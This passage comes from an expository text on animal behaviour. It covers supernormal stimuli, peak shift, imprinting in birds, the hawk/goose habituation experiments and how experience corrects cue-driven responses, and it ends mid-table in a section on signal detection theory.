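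Suppose the rewarded noise activates a single sound-sensitive cell to 0.6 and the unrewarded noise activates it to 0.4. For a new noise that activates the cell to *s*, the difference is 0.6*s* − 0.4*s*, or 0.2*s*. This gives 0.08 for the unrewarded noise, 0.12 for the rewarded one and 0.18 for a noise that activates the cell to 0.9. Louder noises therefore produce stronger predicted responses, until the cell reaches its maximum activation. If the quieter noise is the rewarded one, the difference becomes −0.2*s*, and quieter noises produce stronger predicted responses.

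Colour gives a different result because each receptor responds best to a particular wavelength. As the wavelength changes, some cells become more active and others less, so the total stays roughly constant. A colour far from the rewarded one activates the wrong cells, so the curve falls again.

The model fits some of the older experiments with wild animals. Tinbergen presented male grayling butterflies with paper females in different shades of grey, and the darker the paper female, the more often the males chased it. A larger object stimulates more of the eye, so size may often work in the same way as intensity. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* reports that females responded more to a dummy male 25 per cent longer than the largest males in the area.

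But size does not always have this effect. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, 35 of the 46 newly hatched domestic chicks that made a choice first approached the larger of the red objects. In a second experiment, 24 of 40 first approached smaller objects rather than a large one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the plover's preference comes from having to distinguish its eggs from the surrounding sand. The egg has patches both lighter and darker than the sand. Making the light parts lighter and the dark parts darker increases the contrast with the sand, and eventually produces black speckles on white. They predict that plovers would choose a normal egg over a plain sand-coloured one, and a plain one over a dark egg with light speckles. The original experiment tested neither comparison, so the explanation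 fits the plovers' preference but has not yet been tested on them.

The model also has known gaps. Pigeons trained to respond to a line at a certain angle respond less the further it tilts from that angle, producing the familiar peaked curve. Receptor activities alone do not predict this, because lines at different angles all overlap on the eye in the same small area near the centre. Ghirlanda and Enquist think the receptor signals would have to be processed further before the model could apply.

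### Learned and unlearned gradients

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) compared ethologists' studies of exaggerated stimuli, which mostly dealt with unlearned responses, with psychologists' studies of trained responses. The studies covered insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found the same two shapes of gradient in both fields and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Animals responded much more strongly to new stimuli that varied in intensity than to ones that varied in a quality such as colour, where the amount of stimulation stays constant.

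This explains why the red rod or a giant egg can have a large effect while a pigeon's peak response shifts by only a few nanometres. It does not show that learned and inherited preferences come from the same nerve cells, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves, especially if experimenters measure only how often an animal responds.

Some preferences fit the comparison less easily. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males to which experimenters have attached a crest, although males of their species naturally have none. Female *Physalaemus coloradorum* frogs prefer calls that end with an extra sound made only by males of a related species. Ross-Smith notes that peak shift can explain a preference for an exaggerated version of an existing feature, but not for an entirely new one. Treating the extra sound as a case of greater intensity would stretch that idea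 to fit almost any addition.

She suggests that such hidden preferences may be accidental by-products of how a sensory system works, or may have evolved for another task. For example, females of several fish species prefer red males even where males are not naturally red, perhaps because red marks food rich in carotenoids.

### When selection punishes only one kind of error

These mechanisms explain how an animal can prefer an abnormal stimulus, but not why natural selection hasn't corrected the preference. Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection acts against mistaken responses to stimuli beyond one end of the normal range only if animals encounter such stimuli in nature.

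Suppose gull eggs are about 7 centimetres long and pebbles of about 4 centimetres often lie near the nest. A gull that prefers small objects wastes time on pebbles and leaves fewer descendants. A gull that prefers objects of exactly 7 centimetres and one that prefers the largest object it can find do equally well, because no egg-like object of 12 centimetres ever turns up. Selection therefore favours neither of these two preferences over the other, and the two gulls behave differently only when a zoologist presents a giant dummy egg.

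This closely parallels peak shift. The pebbles correspond to the unrewarded stimulus, and the preference can shift away from them without harming the gull. Staddon's asymmetry explains why selection doesn't eliminate gulls that always prefer larger objects, but not why they should be more common than gulls with an exact preference. Explaining that requires a reason to expect rising response curves, such as the way receptors respond to intensity.

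If Staddon is right, the preference for large eggs should weaken or disappear in birds that regularly meet harmful ones. Parasitic birds lay eggs in the nests of Oriental reed warblers. In *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition*, warblers threw out large model eggs less often than medium ones, but they abandoned nests with large eggs more often. On video, warblers pecked at the models in 84.8 per cent of nests but got rid of only 69.7 per cent of them, and the gap was wider for large eggs. Some birds were probably trying to eject eggs that were too big to move, so the lower ejection rate need not reflect a preference for size.

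Staddon's argument predicts this result, but the result is not a strong test of it. A strong test would compare populations or close relatives that differ in how often they meet oversized foreign eggs but are otherwise alike. The warblers were also responding to eggs already in their nests, whereas Baerends's gulls were choosing which egg to bring in.

### Networks that prefer exaggerated signals

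In 1993, Enquist and Anthony Arak used small artificial neural networks to study how such preferences could affect evolution. Each network received simple pictures of birds on a grid of cells and had to respond to long-tailed males of its own species but not to similar birds with short tails. The researchers randomly changed the networks' connections and kept the networks that did best. The successful networks often responded more strongly to tails longer than any in the pictures used to select them.

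The pictures of males could also change from generation to generation. If females with such networks choose mates, males with slightly longer tails gain an advantage, even though a longer tail does not indicate health or strength. A bias in the receiver alone could therefore lead to exaggerated ornaments. The model was meant to explain preferences like the one in Andersson's experiment, where female widowbirds favoured males with artificially lengthened tails. According to Ross-Smith, later work on chickens' preferences reached similar conclusions.

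Staddon's asymmetry also applied to the networks. They were penalized for responding to short tails, which belonged to the wrong species, but never for responding to very long ones. The result shows that a simple recognition system can acquire a hidden preference under these conditions, but the modellers chose the conditions themselves.

In their 1995 paper *An Exaggerated Preference for Simple Neural Network Models of Signal Evolution?*, Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued that these networks were too simple to stand in for real animals. A bird has to recognize a mate at different distances and angles and against changing backgrounds, and a system that can do this may generalize quite differently from a network that has learned to tell a few small pictures apart.

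Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledged that although a network's preferences follow from its structure and training, they are hard to predict in advance and hard to understand intuitively afterwards. This was one reason they developed the overlap model, which makes its assumptions explicit. They also found that simple networks behaved as the overlap model predicts, so the bias does not depend on the details of one network. Both models, however, rely on a simplified representation of the eye.

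Disadvantages can also stop signals from becoming more exaggerated in nature. Ross-Smith suggests that a parent gull with an extremely stimulating bill might do badly, because its chicks would waste energy on pecking and be slow to switch from the bill to the food. A hidden preference can therefore influence the direction in which a signal evolves without determining how far it goes.

### Junk food, portraits and television

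The psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). In *Supernormal stimuli*, published in The Scientist, she compares the way animals fall for dummies with people's wars, health problems and romantic lives. On Rorotoko, she calls the concept "the single most valuable contribution of ethology" to understanding many problems of modern civilization, and advises people to trust their instincts less.

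Baerends's gull experiments suggest that, to show a product is a supernormal stimulus for people, a researcher would have to name the feature responsible, vary only that feature, and show that the response keeps rising as the feature goes beyond the range people's ancestors encountered. To call the response unlearned, the researcher would also have to rule out experience as the cause. Popularity is not enough evidence, since a product can sell well because it is cheap, convenient or heavily advertised.

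Food looks like the most promising case because sweet and fatty foods plausibly signalled energy when energy was scarce, but the sweetness of an ordinary soft drink is within the natural range. The drink is about a tenth sugar, while honey is about four-fifths. The main change is that people can get sugar more cheaply and more often. Unlike an oystercatcher sitting on a giant dummy egg, which has the cue without the selected target, a person drinking cola gets both the sweetness and the energy, in quantities that can cause harm.

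Artificial sweeteners taste sweet without providing energy, but people often choose them because they know this. A fair test would have to conceal the calorie content and compare foods that were equal in energy, texture and familiarity. Overeating may still have evolutionary causes, but consuming a harmful amount of something that used to be scarce is different from responding more strongly to an exaggerated cue.

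Portraits provide some more direct evidence. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs and found larger and rounder eyes and lips in the portraits. They also asked 42 art students to draw themselves once with a mirror and once from memory, and these self-portraits had larger and rounder eyes and lips too. This shows that artists exaggerate these features in a consistent direction, but not that viewers respond more strongly to the exaggerated faces. Artists and viewers have also learned a great deal from other pictures, which may influence what they draw and prefer.

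Claims that television and other media act as supernormal stimuli are still mostly analogies. A drama differs from ordinary social life in its plot, pace, music, attractive actors and much else, so the fact that people watch for hours does not show which feature, if any, acts as a cue. An experimenter could vary one feature, such as how often faces appear in close-up, but would still need to know its range in daily life and to distinguish an unlearned response from a habit.

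People show peak shift in the laboratory, but they can also work out a rule. Someone who has learned to choose a greenish patch over a bluish one may conclude that greener is better and choose the greenest patch available, whereas someone who responds by similarity should favour a patch only a little greener than the trained one. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift appears when conditions make a rule hard to use. People who choose an extreme version of something may therefore be following a conscious idea of what is better.

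## Imprinting on the wrong object

A greylag goose hatches with only a rough innate sense of what a parent looks like. When it first comes into the light, it looks up, greets almost anything that moves or makes a sound, and runs after the object if it moves away. Lorenz had heard credible reports of goslings following boats after losing their parents. Once a gosling has greeted one object, it is very difficult to make it follow another. Lorenz gave the name imprinting to this early, rapid learning of which object to follow or, later, to court.

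Lorenz became famous as the discoverer of imprinting, but Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen point out that people had known about it for centuries. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits the first description to Douglas Spalding, a nineteenth-century British naturalist who observed it in birds that can walk soon after hatching. Lorenz's mentor Oskar Heinroth hand-reared eagle owls and ravens with his wife Magdalena, but could not breed them because the birds courted the Heinroths instead of each other.

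In 1936, Lorenz kept a gosling away from other geese for more than a week, until it reliably followed people. He then gave it to a turkey hen, which it used for warmth and followed whenever he was out of sight. During the next two weeks he walked past the pair three times, and each time the gosling left the hen to follow him. When it needed less warming, it abandoned her altogether and waited at his front door for a person to come out.

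Lorenz's gosling spent a week with people and then two weeks with a turkey, but it stayed attached to people. Because he tested only one gosling, in one order, the result does not show whether this happened because it met people first or because goslings like people better than turkeys. To find out, he would have needed a second gosling that met the turkey first.

### Following a parent and choosing a mate

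Biologists distinguish filial imprinting, which determines what a young bird follows, from sexual imprinting, which affects what it courts as an adult. Lorenz's own birds show that a bird can follow one kind of object and court another, though he thought the same early experience often determined both.

A pair of greylag geese hatched some Muscovy duck eggs for Lorenz. From their seventh week the young Muscovies ignored the geese and kept company with other Muscovies. Ten months later, the only male among them began to pursue greylag geese of both sexes and tried to mate with them. He had learned what to court long before he was able to do so, but his case does not show when this happened during his several weeks with the geese. Another of Lorenz's birds, a tame jackdaw, flocked with hooded crows, courted people and cared for a young jackdaw.

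A preference for the wrong mate can persist after successful breeding. Portielje, who worked at the Amsterdam zoo, raised a male tiger heron that courted people. The heron refused a female at first but eventually accepted her when the two were left alone, and they reared several broods. Yet whenever Portielje appeared, the male drove her off the nest and invited him to step in and incubate.

Birds ordinarily compare potential mates with the family they were raised with, and are most attracted to those that differ a little. In *Filial Imprinting*, McCabe (2026) reviews experiments in which young male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from their nestmates. Quail of both sexes preferred first cousins to the birds they had grown up with. This preference might help them avoid inbreeding while still choosing their own species.

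### How brief and how permanent?

Lorenz claimed that imprinting happens only during a very short period and that its result is "totally irreversible". He thought that in partridges this period lasted a few hours and ended before the chick could stand.

Later researchers found a longer and more variable period, which they usually call sensitive rather than critical. In domestic chicks and ducklings, it falls within the first few days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control it. Researchers have extended it in chicks by injecting drugs into the brain on the fourth day, but extra thyroid hormone cannot prolong it beyond about ten days. The timing also depends on the setting. *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* reports that, in conditions resembling a natural nest, ducklings do not seem to imprint on their mother's appearance until they have left the nest. Before that, they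 are more attracted to the sight of their siblings.

To measure how lasting the preference is, researchers show some chicks a rotating, illuminated red box and others a blue cylinder, then let each chick choose between the two. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's approach movements directed at the familiar object. A score of 100 means the chick approached only that object, and 50 means it had no preference. This design solves the problem with Lorenz's gosling, because each object is the familiar one for half the chicks.

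McCabe describes an experiment in which chicks saw one of the two objects for either 15 minutes or an hour. The next day, both groups preferred the familiar object about equally. Spending time with the other object before the test significantly weakened this preference, but less so in chicks trained for an hour. Growing up with other chicks also weakens a preference for an artificial object. *Auditory and visual determinants of maternal preference in bobwhite quail neonates* (1988) cites work by Johnston and Gottlieb in which the maternal call altered preferences that birds had formed by sight.

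The memory can also fail without any competing object. In another experiment, chicks saw the red box for two hours in all. Some then rested in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began. Others spent those hours in a wheel that turned at a random moment in every half hour, which kept them from sleeping for long, and they rested afterwards. The chicks that rested first had a mean score of 85, while those disturbed first scored 56, which is hardly a preference.

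Chicks can learn to prefer a particular individual, although Lorenz held that birds imprint only on a species. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, chicks later prefer it to another with similar plumage. Lorenz's account survives only in the claim that early exposure has a large and often lasting effect, which can persist at least until a chicken approaches adulthood. The effect is not instantaneous, and later experience can weaken it.

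### A preference for heads

Lorenz supposed that each species inherits an outline of its companions and that imprinting fills in the rest. If chicks learned equally well from everything around them, they might attach themselves to a stone. Curlews inherit so much detail that even one hatched in an incubator flees from its keeper. Mallard ducklings did not follow a Muscovy duck but followed a white domestic duck, whose call is like a mallard's. Lorenz therefore quacked at seven ducklings as they dried under a heater. They followed him as soon as they could walk, and gave the call of lost ducklings whenever he stopped quacking for long.

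Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn studied the inherited part of imprinting in chicks raised in the dark. Horn's group found that such chicks come to prefer a stuffed jungle fowl hen to an illuminated red box, even though they have seen neither before. The preference does not appear if the chicks sit quietly in a dark incubator, but handling them and putting them in a running wheel is enough to bring it out. This gives them no information about hens, so they cannot have learned the preference from it.

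In 1988, Johnson and Horn tested which features of a hen attract chicks. Chicks preferred an intact hen to a box covered with small, jumbled pieces of hen skin, which had the same colours and texture. They showed no preference either way when the alternative to the intact hen was a hen's head mounted on a box, a body whose large parts were whole but rearranged, a stuffed duck, or a stuffed polecat. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck mattered most, and that the head need not be a hen's.

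Most of that argument rested on chicks showing no preference, which can also happen when a test is too insensitive to detect one. In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) therefore covered the head of one stuffed animal and an equally large part of another's body. They kept chicks in the dark, played them music to bring out the preference, and tested them about 48 hours after hatching. Each chick spent 30 minutes in a running wheel between two slowly rotating objects.

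| Object with a visible head | Alternative | Chicks that ran more towards the head | Mean share of running towards the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | jumbled hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Chick | jumbled chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with wings covered | duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with trunk covered | polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The duck result is the most direct evidence that a visible head attracts chicks, even when it belongs to another species. The bias is mild, since the chicks still did about a third of their running towards the duck with no visible head. The polecat result is harder to interpret, because fear of a predator may have cancelled the attraction of its head, or chicks may not be attracted to a mammal's head. With 14 chicks, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

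### Learning without the bias, and the bias without learning

Researchers first discovered the two processes through brain lesions. A small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), stores information about the object the chick has imprinted on. If researchers remove it on both sides before training, the chick does not imprint, though they have detected no other effect on its behaviour. The lesions strongly impaired imprinting on a coloured box or cylinder, but only partly impaired imprinting on a stuffed jungle fowl. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* traces the discovery of the unlearned bias to this difference.

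An invented example shows how two processes would produce the pattern. Suppose a chick's attraction to an object is the sum of an unlearned bias (3 for the hen, 1 for the box) and a learned one (4 for whichever object it was trained on).

- An intact chick trained on the box is attracted to it by 1 + 4 = 5 and to the hen by 3, so it approaches the box.
- An intact chick trained on the hen is attracted to her by 3 + 4 = 7 and to the box by 1, so it approaches the hen.
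- A chick without an IMM is attracted to the hen by 3 and to the box by 1, whatever its training.

The lesion therefore abolishes the preference for the box but only reduces the preference for the hen. A chick can also come to prefer a wrong object, because the bias toward the hen is only 2 in these sums. That is enough to decide what an untrained chick approaches but not enough to outweigh learning.

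The neurotoxin DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves the bias toward an intact hen unaffected, which is further evidence that the two processes are at least partly separate. However, nerve cells in the IMM were more active in chicks that lacked the bias than in chicks that had it, so this region may be influenced by the bias even though the bias can operate without it.

Researchers have even produced a preference without showing the chick an object. They stimulated the IMM with either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts of electrical pulses per second, for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the frequency of their stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect. The region also seems to matter for mate choice. Adult chickens normally prefer birds slightly different from those they grew up with, but not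 if their IMM was damaged soon after hatching.

### Dots that walk

Chicks also have unlearned preferences for certain kinds of movement. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) tested this in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*. To separate movement from shape and colour, they filmed a walking hen and replaced her with 13 points of light at her main joints. They hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each a single six-minute choice between two animations at opposite ends of a runway. Each comparison used 95 or 100 chicks.

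The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the same dots rotating as a rigid object or drifting at random. They showed no preference between the hen and a walking cat, a potential predator. They also did not prefer the hen to a scrambled version, in which the researchers shifted each dot by a centimetre but kept its movement the same. People who watch the scrambled dots see a creature but cannot identify it.

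Vallortigara and his colleagues concluded that chicks are attracted to semi-rigid motion, in which some points, such as two on the same bone, stay a fixed distance apart while others do not. The scrambled hen fits this explanation less well than they suggest, because two dots on a swinging leg no longer stay a fixed distance apart if they are shifted in different directions. The chicks may instead have responded to how individual dots moved, since the scrambled hen preserved those movements and the rigid and random animations did not.

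Later experiments show that the preferences are selective, and that resembling an animal in some respect is not enough to attract a chick. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed inexperienced chicks two walking hens made of dots, either facing each other or back to back. Females preferred the facing pair, and males had no preference. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the researchers expected chicks to prefer an object that kept the same end forward, as most animals do, but females preferred one that did not, and males again had no preference.

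### An inherited rule for acquiring a target

The head and the walking movement act much like sign stimuli, because chicks approach them without having learned to. In imprinting, the chick then learns what an object looks like while near it, and afterwards seeks out that particular object. Evolution has provided a rule for acquiring a target, but the target itself depends on what the chick meets.

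Chicks raised with either a box or a cylinder prefer the object they grew up with. If the objects were instead sign stimuli of unequal strength, all chicks would prefer the stronger one. Birds can also learn a relation between objects, such as whether their shapes match. Ducklings that had imprinted on two objects of the same shape later preferred a new pair with matching shapes to a pair with different ones, and ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair did the opposite.

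An acquired attachment can produce varied behaviour. Lorenz's greylags walked after him, swam behind him in the Danube, and in one case waited for a person who was not yet in sight. The mallard ducklings at first needed to hear him quack, but much later they treated him as their mother even when he was silent, probably because they had learned his other features.

An animal that imprints on the wrong object can keep inherited responses that fit the object badly. Lorenz reared a budgerigar alone with a celluloid ball, which it preened and courted as if it were another bird's head. A courting male normally grips the female's lower back with one foot, and this bird grasped at the air below the ball. Greylag geese have a separate response to the silver-grey and black pattern on the wings of a flying goose. A young greylag that was devoted to its keeper on land and water would ignore him as soon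 as it took off after another goose.

Whether a gosling that follows a person has made an error depends on the standard. Following evolved to keep a gosling with a parent that will protect it and lead it to food, so by that standard the gosling has gone wrong, even if the person looks after it well. It has still applied the inherited rule correctly, since it attached itself to the first suitable moving thing it met and there was no goose for the rule to pick out. By the standard of the attachment it has acquired, the gosling succeeds when it reaches the person and would fail if it ended up with a goose. It would be odd to say that it has mistaken the person for its mother, because it had no earlier knowledge of her. The case for calling the attachment an error is stronger when it interferes with breeding, as it did when the tiger heron drove his mate from their nest, but even he was not confusing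 Portielje with a heron he would have preferred.

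## How experience corrects a response tied to a cue

Many unlearned responses keep changing as the animal learns what they lead to, although a gosling that imprints on a person tends to go on following people. A gull chick that pecks at its parent's bill often gets fish, while one that pecks at a red shoe gets nothing. Within days, this difference can turn a response to a crude cue into a response to the target it evolved for.

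### How food changes what gull chicks peck at

The laughing gull chicks that Hailman tested in 1959 may have learned to prefer the head of their own species. They came from wild nests and ranged from newly hatched to old enough to be growing flight feathers. Many had probably eaten from a laughing gull's bill. Uli Weidmann, who studied black-headed gulls, suggested testing chicks before their first meal, so that all would have the same experience. Hailman thought a proper comparison of species would have to follow the whole development of pecking in each species.

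He described this work in a monograph, *The ontogeny of an instinct* (1967), and for general readers in *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969). He concluded that the chick's feeding instinct is not fully developed at birth and that experience strongly affects how it develops.

Part of the change is in the chick's aim, which improves for three or four days and then levels off. Ross-Smith reports that Hailman also found an improvement in chicks he kept in the dark. These chicks could not have learned to aim by watching where their pecks landed, so some of the improvement must come from maturing nerves and muscles rather than practice.

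Suppose, for example, that newly hatched chicks hit the bill with 4 pecks in 10. At four days old, chicks kept in the dark hit it with 6 in 10, and chicks raised in the nest hit it with 8 in 10. Maturation would then explain half of the nest chicks' improvement, and something about life in the nest would explain the rest.

Food has a clearer effect on what chicks choose to peck. Weidmann found that several days of food rewards could make chicks peck most at something they had at first found less attractive than the alternatives. Hailman and later researchers trained laughing gull and American herring gull chicks to prefer model heads of other species. A black-headed gull chick that grew up with kittiwakes, which have yellow bills instead of red ones, had the same pecking preferences as kittiwake chicks by its third day. This was only one chick, but it suggests that ordinary parental feeding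 can be enough to change a preference.

Age alone doesn't seem to sharpen the preference. Laughing gull and American herring gull chicks that reach five or six days old without relevant experience peck less selectively at models than hatchlings do.

Psychologists often describe learning from reward with a simple rule. Let *V* be the strength of the chick's response to an object, and let *r* be the value of what a peck brings, such as 10 for food and 0 for nothing. After each peck,

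*V*(new) = *V*(old) + *a* × (*r* − *V*(old)),

where *a* sets how fast the chick learns. In the invented example below, *a* is 0.2, and the chick ignores any object with a strength below 2.

| Times the chick has met the object | Parent's bill (gives food) | Red shoe sole (gives nothing) | Dull grey bill (would give food) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
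| 10 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

At first the chick is almost as interested in the shoe as in the bill, but after five encounters it no longer pecks at the shoe. It never learns that the grey bill would have fed it, because it never pecks at that bill. Real chicks have a similar limitation. Ross-Smith cites work by Margolis and colleagues showing that food can train a chick to prefer a model only if untrained hatchlings already peck at it to some extent.

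The unlearned preference therefore has to be good enough to get the chick its first meals, from which it then learns what to peck. Pecking that seems indiscriminate in a day-old chick may become well directed. Within a week, gull chicks also learn to recognize their parents by sight and voice, so an older wild chick may ignore a cardboard head that a hatchling would have pecked.

A chick's response to its parents' calls may be even less accurate at first. Herring gull chicks raised in a laboratory without adults rarely approach when they hear their own species' mew call, and they respond more strongly to the mew calls of two other species. When an experimenter played herring gull mew calls during feedings, the chicks responded to them significantly more by seven days of age.

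Other young birds also learn about food by being with their parents. Ring doves depend completely on their parents at first and begin to feed themselves in their third and fourth weeks. In *Development of Pecking in Ring Doves*, Balsam and Deich describe how contact with both food and parents teaches the young to identify food and eat it.

A response can also weaken when no food follows. Black-headed gull chicks normally peck at their parent's red bill, but the bill loses its effect if pecking it brings no food. At five or six days old, laughing gull chicks that had regularly seen model heads without receiving food pecked at them much less than chicks of the same age that had never seen them. The experiment could not show whether the experienced chicks had learned that the models did not provide food or had just become used to them.

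### Hawks and geese overhead

In habituation, an animal responds less and less to a harmless thing it meets repeatedly, even if no reward was ever involved. This can make the animal look as if it had inherited a response to a precise cue. The best-known example is the fear that young birds show when a hawk flies over.

Oskar Heinroth had noticed that domestic chickens are most alarmed by birds with short necks and long tails. In 1937, Lorenz and Tinbergen moved cardboard silhouettes over young birds of several species to find out which features frightened them. Tinbergen later wrote that any bird or cardboard dummy with a short neck made the young birds try to escape, whatever its colour or the shape of its wings and tail.

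He also described a silhouette with a short projection at one end and a long one at the other. It looked like a hawk with a long tail when it moved with the short end in front, and like a goose with a long neck when it moved the other way. Goslings showed fear when it moved in the hawk direction. This controlled for size, colour and outline, because only the direction of movement changed, as in Ewert's comparison of worms and anti-worms.

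Lorenz interpreted their work differently. In his account, the shape of the model mattered only to turkeys. Every model alarmed the other species, and he thought an object moving slowly for its size could be enough to alarm a bird.

Hirsch, Lindley and Tolman could not reproduce the effect with Leghorn chickens in 1955, and neither could McNiven with ducklings in 1960. Leghorns are a domestic breed, so they may have lost a response that wild birds still have. But Tinbergen had claimed that the short neck frightened young ducks, geese and relatives of the chicken in general, and the failures count against such a broad claim.

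Wolfgang Schleidt published two sets of experiments in 1961. In the first, he showed silhouettes to free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys. The birds feared all the shapes, and their fear declined over repeated trials. In the second, he used five bronze turkeys raised in windowless rooms, which had never seen anything fly. Their responses fitted selective habituation rather than an inherited fear of the hawk's outline. In selective habituation, an animal's response weakens to things it sees often but remains intact for things it rarely sees.

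Suppose a young bird's alarm at any flying shape starts at 10. Its alarm at a particular shape then falls by a tenth each time that shape passes over harmlessly. After 20 geese and 2 hawks, its alarm is about 1.2 for a goose and 8.1 for a hawk. An experimenter who tested the bird now might conclude that it was born with a hawk detector, but the same bird would fear geese more if it had seen 20 hawks and 2 geese.

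Showing every model equally often solved the problem of uneven exposure in Tinbergen's tests of the red patch, but it would not help if the uneven exposure happened before the experiment began. Researchers can tell whether the preference is unlearned only by testing birds whose earlier experience is known.

Some evidence suggests a small unlearned difference between responses to hawk and goose shapes. Mueller and Parker (1980) kept mallard ducklings in a brooder and carried them to the laboratory in opaque containers, so they could not have seen birds overhead. The ducklings' heart rates varied more in response to a hawk model than to a goose model. Moore and Mueller (1982) found the same in domestic chicks, although the chicks showed no obviously fearful behaviour. A more variable heart rate may reflect attention rather than fear. Still, with only five turkeys, Schleidt could easily have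 missed a weak bias towards the hawk shape.

The best explanation is probably that young birds start with a broad alarm at things moving overhead, perhaps slightly stronger for some shapes, and that habituation removes most of their alarm at harmless birds. They still fear whatever they seldom see, which usually includes hawks, because predators are scarcer than other birds. But the response doesn't match danger exactly, since a rare harmless bird should frighten them too.

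Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter (2011), in *The hawk/goose story*, treat the silhouettes as a continuing model for studying selective habituation. They relate this habituation to exposure therapy, in which people with a phobia repeatedly face what they fear without coming to harm. They also discuss the hawk silhouettes that people use to deter songbirds. If songbirds habituate as the turkeys did, a silhouette that stays in the same place should soon stop working.

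### Toads, bees and a silvery ball

Habituation needs only repeated exposure, but an animal can learn faster when a mistake hurts. A bee is a small moving object of about the right size for prey, so an inexperienced common toad snaps at it and may get stung in the mouth. After a few such meals, the toad refuses bees but goes on eating mealworms, so it has kept its response to small moving objects and learned an exception.

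The exception also depends on a cue. The American biologists Jane and Lincoln Brower found that toads with experience of bumblebees also refused robber flies, which look like bumblebees but have no sting. These toads now made the opposite error, passing up food because it resembled something painful. This error is harder to correct, because a toad that never snaps at the fly cannot learn that it is harmless.

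Meeting the real target can also narrow a response without any pain. Seitz raised one male cichlid (*Astatotilapia*) in isolation and tested it with dummies. It fought the same simple models as other males, but its courtship was much less selective, and even a silvery ball could trigger it. Males raised normally never courted any model, however closely it resembled a female.

Tinbergen took this as proof that conditioning changes the mechanism behind courtship. Presumably a normal male learns what females are like by living among them, and a ball then has too few of the right features. But a male that has never been able to court might also accept a ball because he is unusually ready, even if he would prefer a female. Isolated ring doves, for example, court empty space. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let an isolated male live with females, remove them for long enough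 to restore his readiness, and then offer him the ball again. If he ignored it, he had probably learned something about females.

A difference between the sexes may explain why experience changes courtship in this fish but not fighting. A male's glossy colour and jewel-like spots give the inherited filter plenty to respond to. Tinbergen noted that the female has no structures or movements that one would expect to be releasers. If an inherited filter could pick out little about her, males may have to learn the rest of what distinguishes her.

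Male and female African jewel fish look much alike. A male initially tells them apart by behaviour, because a female stops displaying and becomes submissive. Later, the fish learn to recognise their own mates as individuals.

Familiarity does not always protect a mate from attack, however. Male flickers, a kind of North American woodpecker, have a black "moustache" that females lack. The American zoologist G. K. Noble gave the female of a pair in his garden a moustache of glued-on black feathers. Her own mate attacked her vigorously, but accepted her again once the feathers were gone. Noble thought that males learn to respond to the moustache, though Tinbergen could not see what evidence he had for this.

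### When correction fails

Experience can correct a response only if the animal makes the response, the outcome differs between the right object and the wrong one, and the animal can change what it does next time. Any of these conditions may not be met.

A mistake may have no consequence that the animal can notice, as when a gull incubates a wooden dummy egg. The dummy feels much like a real egg beneath the bird, and a real egg also lies still for most of incubation. The main difference is that no chick hatches from the dummy, which the gull could notice only after weeks of sitting, and not at all if the experimenter removes the dummy sooner.

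Corrective experience can also come too late. According to *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, filial imprinting needs no obvious reward, so a young bird can form an attachment before it has any evidence that the object is useful. Sexual preferences can be just as hard to change. Portielje's tiger heron bred successfully, which gave him much better evidence about mates than his upbringing had, but he still preferred his keeper.

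An animal cannot learn from a response that kills it. A worker honeybee has a barbed sting, and when she stings a mammal, it usually lodges in the skin and tears out of her body, which kills her. Bees defending a hive will also sting a piece of dark leather waved at the entrance, and researchers count the stings left in it to measure how defensive a colony is. A bee that leaves her sting in the leather cannot learn to tell it from an animal. The response can improve only over generations, if colonies whose workers waste fewer stings produce more offspring.

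## Why natural selection settles for crude cues

Natural selection can favour a better detector only if an animal's ancestors often met things that resembled the target and lost enough by responding to them. A honeybee colony would waste fewer stings if its guards could tell leather from a living mammal. But people rarely wave leather at a hive, and each wasted sting kills only one worker, so the colony would gain very little from better discrimination.

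### What a better detector is worth

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, makes this precise. Let *p* be the cue's reliability, which is the chance that it marks its target on a given occasion. Let *B* be the benefit of responding when the target is there and *C* the cost of responding when it is not. An animal that ignores the cue gets 0. An animal that responds gets, on average,

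*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*,

so it should respond when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose that responding to a true cue brings a benefit of 10 and responding to a false one brings a loss of 1. If the cue is 95 per cent reliable, responding yields an average of 9.5 − 0.05 = 9.45. If it is 5 per cent reliable, the average is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. Gains and losses balance when 1 cue in 11 is true, so responding is beneficial on average until false cues outnumber true ones by ten to one.

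A perfect detector would respond to every target and nothing else, which yields *p* × *B*. The last column below compares it with the better of two simple policies, always responding to the cue and never responding.

| Reliability | Always respond | Perfect detector | Gain from the perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
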